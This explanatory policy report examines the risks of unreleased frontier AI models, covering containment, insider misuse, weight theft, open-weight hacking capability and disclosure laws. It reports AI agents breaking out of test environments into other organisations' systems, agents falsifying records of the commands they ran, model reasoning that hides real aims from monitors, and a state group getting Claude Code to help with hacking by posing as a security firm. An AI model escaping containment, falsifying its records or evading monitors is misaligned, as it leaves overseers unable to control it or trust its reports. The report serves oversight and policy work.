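On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers a model's whole path from training to release. 日本時事新聞 reports that frontier training now takes place without a live internet connection, and that OpenAI has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out so that it can find weaknesses. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they stop the job automatically. Staff can also order a stop through a central system, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, not counting the time it takes someone to notice a problem and decide to act.

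OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. The company calls the first move a big change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before that move, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions. Afterwards, it monitors all staff use of frontier models.

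These changes address most of what went wrong in July, but the description of them is OpenAI's own, and the company admits that its methods are unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration.

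### Outsiders using a restricted model

A company that shares a restricted model relies on its partners' employees, contractors and passwords as well as its own. An outsider who borrows or steals a partner's login can use the model without access to the weights. The requests may look like ordinary customer traffic to the developer.

Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without authorization since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them had access through work for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg's source said that the group wanted to play with new models and had not used Mythos for hacking. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems, and that it had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

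The claim that the group meant no harm comes from an unnamed source, and Anthropic was lucky if it is true. This kind of breach is easier to repair than theft of the weights, because the model was still running on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled. The company could close the accounts and review the records of what people had asked.

### Insiders

An employee who already has permission to use an unfiltered version of the model could ask it to find flaws in widely used software, then sell the exploits or pass them to a foreign government. The employee could also copy the model or secretly alter it. If the company keeps poor records of internal use, it may be unable to trace a later attack to one of its own staff.

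Delaney and colleagues suggest judging the risk from insiders by means, motive and opportunity. A more capable model gives an insider greater means. Staff vetting can uncover some motives, and limits on access reduce opportunity. Delaney and colleagues also point out that AI makes the traditional insider problem worse because the model is both a powerful tool for a malicious employee and a valuable thing to steal.

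The closest well-documented case to insider misuse of a frontier model is a theft of trade secrets. In January 2026 a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI technology for China's benefit. Hostile governments also try to place people inside technology companies. Nextgov reported in December that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there. Neither case shows that anyone has misused a frontier model from the inside, but they show that people try to get into positions where they could.

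A company can reduce the danger by keeping the filters on for its own staff. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now applies the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons internally as it does for the public. Researchers who work on the model at earlier stages may still need versions without the filters.

### Stealing the weights

A foreign intelligence service might start by taking over an employee's account, compromising a supplier or recruiting someone on the staff. It would then look for a system that holds the model's weights and copy them, perhaps slowly enough to avoid attention. The developer couldn't switch off the stolen copy or see what anyone did with it, and might never learn that it existed.

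The usual starting point for discussing defenses is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. It sets out five security levels, and each one corresponds to the attacker it should stop:

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
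| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mostly in how much a state wants the model. An intelligence service that makes one theft a national priority can spend years on it, use its best zero-days and combine hacking with human agents. RAND recommended keeping the weights on a small number of closely watched systems, giving far fewer people access to them, encrypting them even while the model runs, and running a serious program against insider threats. It judged that protection against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years, probably with government help.

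One of RAND's ideas is to limit how fast data can physically leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the only connection out carries one megabyte per second. A thief using the connection's full capacity would need about 23 days to copy the model. The text a model writes for its users is tiny by comparison, so the limit could slow a thief far more than it slows ordinary work.

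Such a limit is harder to apply to research, because the people and programs that train a model have to move large files. Delaney and colleagues note that AI systems meant to automate research will also need extensive access to code, training systems and computing power. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, for fear of helping competitors. If so, the most valuable models to steal will be unreleased ones.

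Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since compared their security measures with RAND's levels. Outsiders can't easily check how well a company is doing, partly because a detailed public account would help attackers. But in July, OpenAI's agents got administrator access to a research cluster. This is discouraging because an agent running on a company's own machines is in much the same position as an insider, and level 3 is supposed to stop insiders. OpenAI has not said that the agents reached any model weights there. It has since tightened access to weights and quarantined those of the model responsible.

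On December 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that it was working with AI companies to defend against foreign intelligence services. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that these services "are actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people." The article adds that the NSA reportedly feared China could steal American companies' recent AI discoveries about breaking encryption. A spy could use those findings without having the weights of the model that made them.

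The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the NSA's statement also seemed to answer reports about cryptography research. According to those reports, the agency was considering sweeping restrictions, including security clearances for some of the work, and companies had paused research under its pressure. The agency denied that it was slowing technology down, but DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that it did not say whether it had asked for a pause. The statement is good evidence that the US government thinks foreign services are attempting theft, but it gives no example of a successful theft and does not show how often they succeed.

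### Are unreleased models safer because few people use them?

There is a reasonable case that unreleased models are less dangerous than public ones. Criminals can't use an unreleased model unless they first get access to it. The developer knows who its users are and can switch the model off without cutting off millions of customers. As Delaney and colleagues argue, the model's weights are also probably no easier to steal than a public model's.

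Using a model internally first can also reveal problems while they are still fairly small. In July 2026, OpenAI described an unreleased model for long tasks that had misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and built a new monitor. When it replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. If the company had relied on the earlier tests and released the model, its customers would have been the ones to find these problems.

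But a model with few users can still be used heavily. OpenAI's ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents without anyone reading along as they worked. In another research project, the company ran 10,000 agents on a single famous mathematical problem. A public model may have far more users, but most of them aren't running thousands of agents with reduced safeguards inside an AI company's network.

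The claim about close monitoring was false in July, because OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that went wrong. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. It found that the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. On that measure, the unreleased setup was much more dangerous than the released one.

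Monitoring can miss things even when it is switched on. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company's training is meant to keep models from learning to hide their intentions. In the July incident, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, so that the recorded commands were not the ones they had run.

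Keeping a model unreleased protects the public from criminals who would otherwise sign up to use it. It protects much less against the model's own agents, a dishonest employee or a spy. In those cases, safety depends on how well the company monitors itself. OpenAI is probably better at that now than it was in July, but it improved after its agents had broken into another company, and outsiders learned how poor its monitoring had been only because OpenAI told them.

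## How long before others have the same abilities?

Open-weight models have been matching the hacking ability of the leading companies' models after about four to seven months, according to the best tests of 2026. But a company may have been using its model for months before outsiders can measure that delay.

The internal gap is the time between a company's staff starting to use a model and the public getting one as good. The outside gap is the time between a leading company releasing or announcing a model and someone else having one as good. Defenders can use the outside gap to prepare, but they can use the internal gap only if someone tells them about the model.

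### The internal gap

Mythos Preview is the case with the clearest dates. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, reached general users on June 9, 2026, which was 63 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 105 days after its staff began using it. The public was therefore about three and a half months behind Anthropic's staff, and Fable 5's filters kept ordinary customers further behind in hacking.

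One case can't establish an average, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the internal gap in months. The gap clearly varies a lot. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before releasing it, while Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 at all.

The gap could widen if a company's best model speeds up its research and nobody else can use that model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look outsiders have had at whether this is happening. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team tentatively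 estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The factor of two is quite uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, or because Anthropic's own figure is partly noise.

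The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that the public models alone are compatible with one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. In his view, the acceleration only becomes clear once the chart includes internal models. A widening internal gap would produce this pattern. But a company's newest models are nearly always internal at first, so the latest points on the chart would be internal ones even if the gap in months had stayed the same.

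The gap in ability between companies and their customers is probably widening, even if the delay before release isn't growing. If a company always waits three months before a release and doubles its pace of research, its lead in ability over its customers will roughly double. METR did not measure hacking separately, but building an exploit is the kind of well-specified task it had in mind, since a program can check whether the exploit works.

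### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take METR's word that it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

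Anthropic's earlier public statement shows how much can get lost this way. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it that the figure was so close to two.

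METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government that relied on the public report would have seen less cause for concern than METR did.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

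Open-weight models are the most useful measure of how far outsiders lag behind frontier developers, because once one is good enough, anyone can get it, including people no company would accept as a customer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step network attack, it only got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the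 network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long task.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best, earning 21.4% of the available points on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten exploit-building tasks.

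A month after GLM-5.2, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. The two governments tested it together, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 steps of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. It was much weaker than the leading models at writing exploits. It never ran code of its own choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading models did so on 20 of them on average. As of July, Mythos Preview's main advantage had not yet spread to open-weight models.

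By December, Moonshot's newer model had done about as well as Mythos 5 in tests on three new simulated networks with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November, so the lag was four months to release and five to published weights. This matters more than the July results because people can now download a model that attacks simulated networks about as well as one Anthropic had restricted to chosen users. The network tests did not measure whether it builds browser exploits as well as Mythos 5 does.

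Meanwhile, the leading models have improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, took over AISI's hardest network in every completed run. The network has no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag is at the upper end of AISI's range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is level in hacking with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. Open-weight models therefore seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, though these estimates are too rough for a difference of two or three months to mean much.

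### What a lag of a few months means

A lag in months says little without the speed of progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* supplies one measure of it, the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete alone. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader that is 4 to 7 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long:

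2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

AISI previously estimated a doubling every 8 months. At that rate, the same lag would mean only a 1.4- to 1.8-fold difference in ability. So the lag can get shorter in months while the gap in ability stays the same or even grows. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend.

Followers can also shorten the lag by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one and gets some of the ability without the safeguards. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee in June that large-scale distillation against companies' terms made the other cyber threats worse. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and those companies have an interest in stopping distillation. Distillation does work, but it requires access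 to the stronger model's answers, so a model that stays inside the company is harder to distill than one on sale. Stealing the model's weights would remove the lag altogether.

Meserole also argued that the new hacking abilities were on trend and should not have surprised anyone. If so, governments could forecast the next jump without seeing an unreleased model. But the testimony's clearest numbers are from a software engineering benchmark, where forecasters had predicted a score of 87% for early 2026 and Mythos scored 93%. On Epoch AI's index of hacking tests, by contrast, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend. A forecast based on general coding scores would have missed much of that lead.

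### Cheap models that are good enough

An attacker may not need the best model if a cheap one can try many times. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that models such as GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did well on many hacking tasks in tests by the security company XBOW. Six months earlier, such models tended to get lost in long tasks, so more time didn't help. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, says that with enough time they can now overtake a frontier model. Ziegler doesn't think they are catching up as such, but says they have become good enough to be worth their price.

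AISI calculated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Someone could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. That wouldn't help much in The Last Ones, where V4-Pro did worse than the older and smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 could both solve every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

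Known flaws are a more immediate worry. Mozilla's fixes for Firefox can become public before users receive the update containing them. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits require only one click from the victim. Even users who install updates promptly are exposed, because the update isn't available yet.

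### The Cyber Weapon Index

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton compared 18 American and Chinese models in August. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) scores each model on finding flaws in compiled programs and on how far it gets in an attack on a company-style network. The index is the average of the two scores. Some of the results were:

| Model | Finding flaws | Attacking a network | Index |
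|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos (US) | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 (US) | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (US) | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (US) | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (China) | 13 | 34 | 23 |

Seventeen of the 18 models got into the network at some point. Four, including GLM-5.2, took full control of it in at least some conditions, but only Mythos could do so from outside, without starting with a stolen password. Booz Allen calls the network "defended", but the defenses it describes are logs and intrusion sensors, not people responding to the attacks.

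In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria (2026) approves of the fairly simple design, pointing out that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag puzzles. The flaw-finding half is limited, though, because it uses only two programs, one with a planted flaw and one with a real one. The results depend almost entirely on the real flaw, which only Mythos 5 understood well enough to exploit. Refusals may also have lowered some scores, since OpenAI's general model refused one stealth task that its cyber version carried out.

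Booz Allen's data don't fully support some of its conclusions. It sees "no substantial differentiation" between American and Chinese models, yet the nine American models average 38 on its index and the nine Chinese ones average 19. Part of that gap comes from including several small Chinese models, but the best American model also scored more than twice as high as the best Chinese one. The firm predicts that most models will be able to carry out a complete attack within six months, or by about February 2027, but doesn't explain how it arrived at that date. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it benefits if officials think time is short. It has since published an edition with newer models and revised rankings, so the August scores are out of date.

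Booz Allen's most useful finding is that Claude Sonnet rivaled Mythos when it had an attack harness, software that connects the model to tools and memory. Booz Allen gives no scores for this comparison, but Anthropic has seen a large effect of a similar kind. In an experiment Johnson reports, Anthropic's agents searched 15 open-source projects and found 21 flaws when they worked separately and 266 when they coordinated, though the coordinated search used about four times as many tokens. An attacker who can't get a better model may therefore get much of the benefit from better software around an old one, and the open-weight tests probably understate what a determined group could do.

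### What have attackers used so far?

The documented attacks by people using AI didn't need an undisclosed model, as far as anyone can tell.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which AI did most of the work, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding product, against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. It got the model to help by claiming to be a security firm doing defensive tests. The model was publicly available, and the campaign took place several months before Mythos Preview existed.

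There is less evidence on the second case. Booz Allen writes that by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organizations in an Asian country. It doesn't name the country or the model. This may well be the July intrusion against Taiwan's government, where investigators couldn't identify the model either. Nothing known about the operation required an undisclosed model, but nobody can rule out that one was used.

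Meserole testified that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had all used advanced AI agents in their operations, and that fairly unskilled criminals were selling AI-written ransomware. But by September, Sanabria had seen little evidence that attackers were routinely using AI to create zero-days. Most criminals don't need them because they can still exploit old, unpatched flaws. This is somewhat reassuring, but mostly about opportunistic criminals. A spy agency with a secret model would have good reason to use it sparingly, and an exploit doesn't show which model wrote it.

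### How long would defenders be exposed?

A simple calculation shows how these delays interact. Count months from the day a new ability first exists inside some company. Let *g* be the month in which defenders get a warning, *f* the number of months they need to make repairs, and *p* the month in which attackers gain the same ability. Defenders finish in month *g* + *f*, so they are exposed for

max(0, *g* + *f* − *p*) months.

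All the figures below are illustrative.

| Scenario | *g* | *f* | *p* | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning, attackers wait for an open-weight model | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| The same, but a thief takes the weights at the start | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| The warning comes three months later | 4 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Defenders work twice as fast | 1 | 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| A hostile state builds the model and outsiders learn of it after six months | 6 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

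The first row is close to what happened with Mythos Preview. Partners got access about six weeks after internal use began, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public in the ninth month. The nine months for repairs are a guess. A browser maker can ship a patch within days, while a hospital or a power company may take years to replace old equipment, so *f* differs among them. Attackers also gain an ability at different times, since a state may have it long before a criminal does.

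Every month of secrecy before the warning adds a month of exposure, unless defenders have time to spare. Keeping a model unreleased helps only if it delays *p* by more than it delays *g*. A company can achieve this by restricting its model and warning defenders at once. In the last row, secrecy helps only the attacker, and the only ways to shorten the exposure are to discover the model sooner or make repairs faster.

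## What must companies tell governments about unreleased models?

Companies have to tell governments fairly little, and often not until months after their staff start using a model. California requires the largest developers to send it a confidential summary of the risks from internal use about every three months, and New York will require the same from January 1, 2027. EU law may require more, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers a model that only the company's own staff use. US federal law places no general duty on companies to report.

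### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its most important duties for unreleased models apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now nearly a copy of California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that an amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the biggest remaining difference is the deadline for reporting an incident,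 which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. A Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply, but it binds only those that sign it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
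| Who must report on unreleased models | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model has some link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What triggers a report | A three-month schedule, an incident or a release | The same, plus registration | Passing the computing threshold, an incident or a release |
| Routine reports | Summary of internal-use risks | The same | Notice within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing the model will pass it; full report on the model at release |
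| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

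A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million under the EU's rules, but only up to $1 million per violation under California's.

New York will also keep a public register of large developers. Developers must renew their entries every two years, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) lists a fine of $1,000 a day for not filing. Registration has already opened, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November. California has no register, so its officials have to work out themselves which companies the law covers.

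A start-up could train a very strong model, sell nothing, and live on its investors' money. Under the revenue test, it would not have to send either state a summary of its internal risks. California would still expect it to report serious incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large developers.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 calculations, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Companies had to start reporting once they planned a training run, so the government could have learned about a model long before its release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies can now choose whether to submit their models for federal testing.

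A Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights. It would ban companies from deploying a model without complying, but only when the model leaves the company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the federal government as opposing state rules on frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a new federal law could remove the state reports without replacing them.

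### Which hacking risks count?

SB 53 is about catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack would probably fall outside this definition if a dishonest employee used an unreleased model to build the exploits but directed the attack personally. A company can therefore comply with SB 53 without telling California how much its model would help a human hacker.

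SB 53's rules on incidents are even narrower. They require a company to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, even if the model is unreleased and the thief is a foreign intelligence service. Defenders would want to know about the theft immediately, because the thief could start using the model the same day.

An incident is also reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in may have qualified, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of what they had done. But a lawyer could argue that it didn't, because nobody was hurt and the damage was probably far below $1 billion.

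SB 53 lets California pass incident reports and employees' complaints on to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention companies' summaries of internal risks. The Office of Emergency Services has to limit those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The office could learn from a summary that a company has a dangerous hacking model and have no clear authority to tell the federal agencies that could help defenders prepare.

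*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The platform would solve the technical part of the problem, but California might still need to change its law.

### Why internal use is hard to regulate

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three gaps in these laws, all of which result from treating an AI model like an ordinary product that a company finishes, checks and then sells.

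**It is unclear when the duties begin.** SB 53 and RAISE both require a company to review its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the model. The company must publish a safety report only when it gives the model to a third party for use, and giving it to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count. Some customers were trying Mythos Preview in March 2026, before its announcement. Whether that required a public report depends on whether they were using the model or mainly evaluating it, and the two may be hard to tell apart.

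**A model can change between reports.** Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable. But if the company judges each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to disclose anything new until the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code ties updates to changes in ability, which is better in principle, but the company still decides which changes are big enough to report.

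**Regulators don't know what to ask for.** Customers, researchers and journalists notice what a product on sale can do, but an internal model gets no such outside attention. Some laws let officials demand detailed information, but officials first have to know there is something to ask about. New York's register lists which companies are covered but doesn't show which models they have.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model is used for, such as important work or work with reduced safeguards, rather than on whether the company calls that use research. Duties would then match the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. A threshold for the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but a company can run a harmless model heavily and a dangerous one only occasionally.

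### A hacking model that stays internal for six months

Suppose a large American company starts using a new model internally on February 1, 2027, and releases it on August 1. From the first day, the model is far better at building exploits than any model on sale. The company operates in California and New York and plans to sell the model in Europe. It sent its most recent quarterly summaries on January 31. It obeys every law but discloses nothing beyond what the law requires.

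| | February: internal use starts | May: three months later | August: release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nothing about this model | Confidential summary of any risk assessment | Second summary; public safety report |
| New York | The company's name is on the register | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU, if internal use doesn't count | Notice that the model passes the computing threshold | Nothing new | Full report on the model |
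| EU, if internal use counts | The notice and a full report | Updates, if the company thinks the model has changed materially | Updated report |
| US federal government | Nothing | Nothing | Only what the company publishes |

The European notice could arrive even before February, because companies usually know in advance how much computing power they will use. But officials would learn from it only that the model is large. The May summaries might not help much either, because a company that concluded its model was unlikely to cause a billion-dollar attack on its own could summarize that assessment honestly and say little about exploits.

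In the previous section's illustrative example, defenders need nine months for repairs, and attackers match the unreleased model's ability in month eight. If defenders first hear about the model at release, in month six, they are exposed for seven months (6 + 9 − 8). If California could pass on the May summary, and it contained enough detail, the exposure would fall to four months.

The example makes pessimistic assumptions about the company's behavior, but its timing is not unusually unfavorable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using it. If a company reports every 91 days, there is only a 46% chance that a filing date will fall within a given 42-day period. SB 53 also lets a company propose another "reasonable schedule", so the interval might be longer.

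### The EU inquiries and the research exemption

The European Commission is already looking into unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems. By mid-October 2026, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

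The Next Web also reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. Their case is reasonable. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. The Hugging Face attack came out of a benchmark test, and OpenAI had never meant to release the main model involved. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that seems to mean deliberate trials outside the laboratory. It is much less clear whether it also includes a laboratory test that escapes.

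The exemption in Article 2(8) less clearly covers a model that staff use every day, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". Kwon and Casper therefore read the exemption as covering only work done before any use, internal or external. Article 2(6) also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models doesn't qualify.

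The Act regulates AI *models* when a company places them on the market, but "own use" refers to AI *systems*, which are models combined with other software. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for some purely internal uses, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This supports the Commission's position, though recitals only help to interpret a law and don't create duties. A company might also avoid the question by keeping the model away from its staff in the EU.

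The Commission seems to have a good argument about everyday internal use and a harder case to make about tests, but the incidents that prompted its inquiries were tests.

### What should companies report?

Two papers from 2026 propose what companies should disclose about internal models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list questions about a model's abilities, its uses, its safeguards and the company's rules for using it. They would give priority to four:

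- What bad behavior does the company watch for, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- How much of the work on training new models do human experts review?

They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly.

Delaney and colleagues designed a reporting template that would work in California, New York and the EU. A company would report on its riskiest internal systems, mainly those more capable or less restricted than anything it has released. It would argue that using them is acceptably safe and include the best arguments against that conclusion. If a new model substantially undermined the company's argument, it would have 14 days to send a full update. It would still report every quarter, in case many small changes added up to a large one.

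For cyber defense, the most valuable item on either list is the comparison with public models. Charnock and colleagues mention a sudden jump in hacking ability as an example of what companies should report, and a government that learned of one would know to start preparing. The company should also give the model's expected release date and its results on exploit-building tests. Cybench, one of the tests Delaney and colleagues suggest, is now too easy to be useful here.

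The 14-day deadline is just as important. In the example above, officials would hear about the model in mid-February instead of May. If they warned defenders the same day, the exposure would fall from seven months to about one and a half.

The next most useful information concerns access. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report how many employees and contractors can use versions with weaker filters, whether the company logs what they do, and any security breaches. Governments need this information because theft or misuse would leave defenders less time to prepare. The question about human review of training matters for other reasons, but the answer would do little to help a hospital or bank prepare for attacks.

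### Trade secrets and spies

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy or alert competitors to a new model long before release. Rivals might also speed up their own internal research if the figures showed a large shift toward it. The researchers suggest giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted evaluators, and publishing summaries, in some cases after a short delay.

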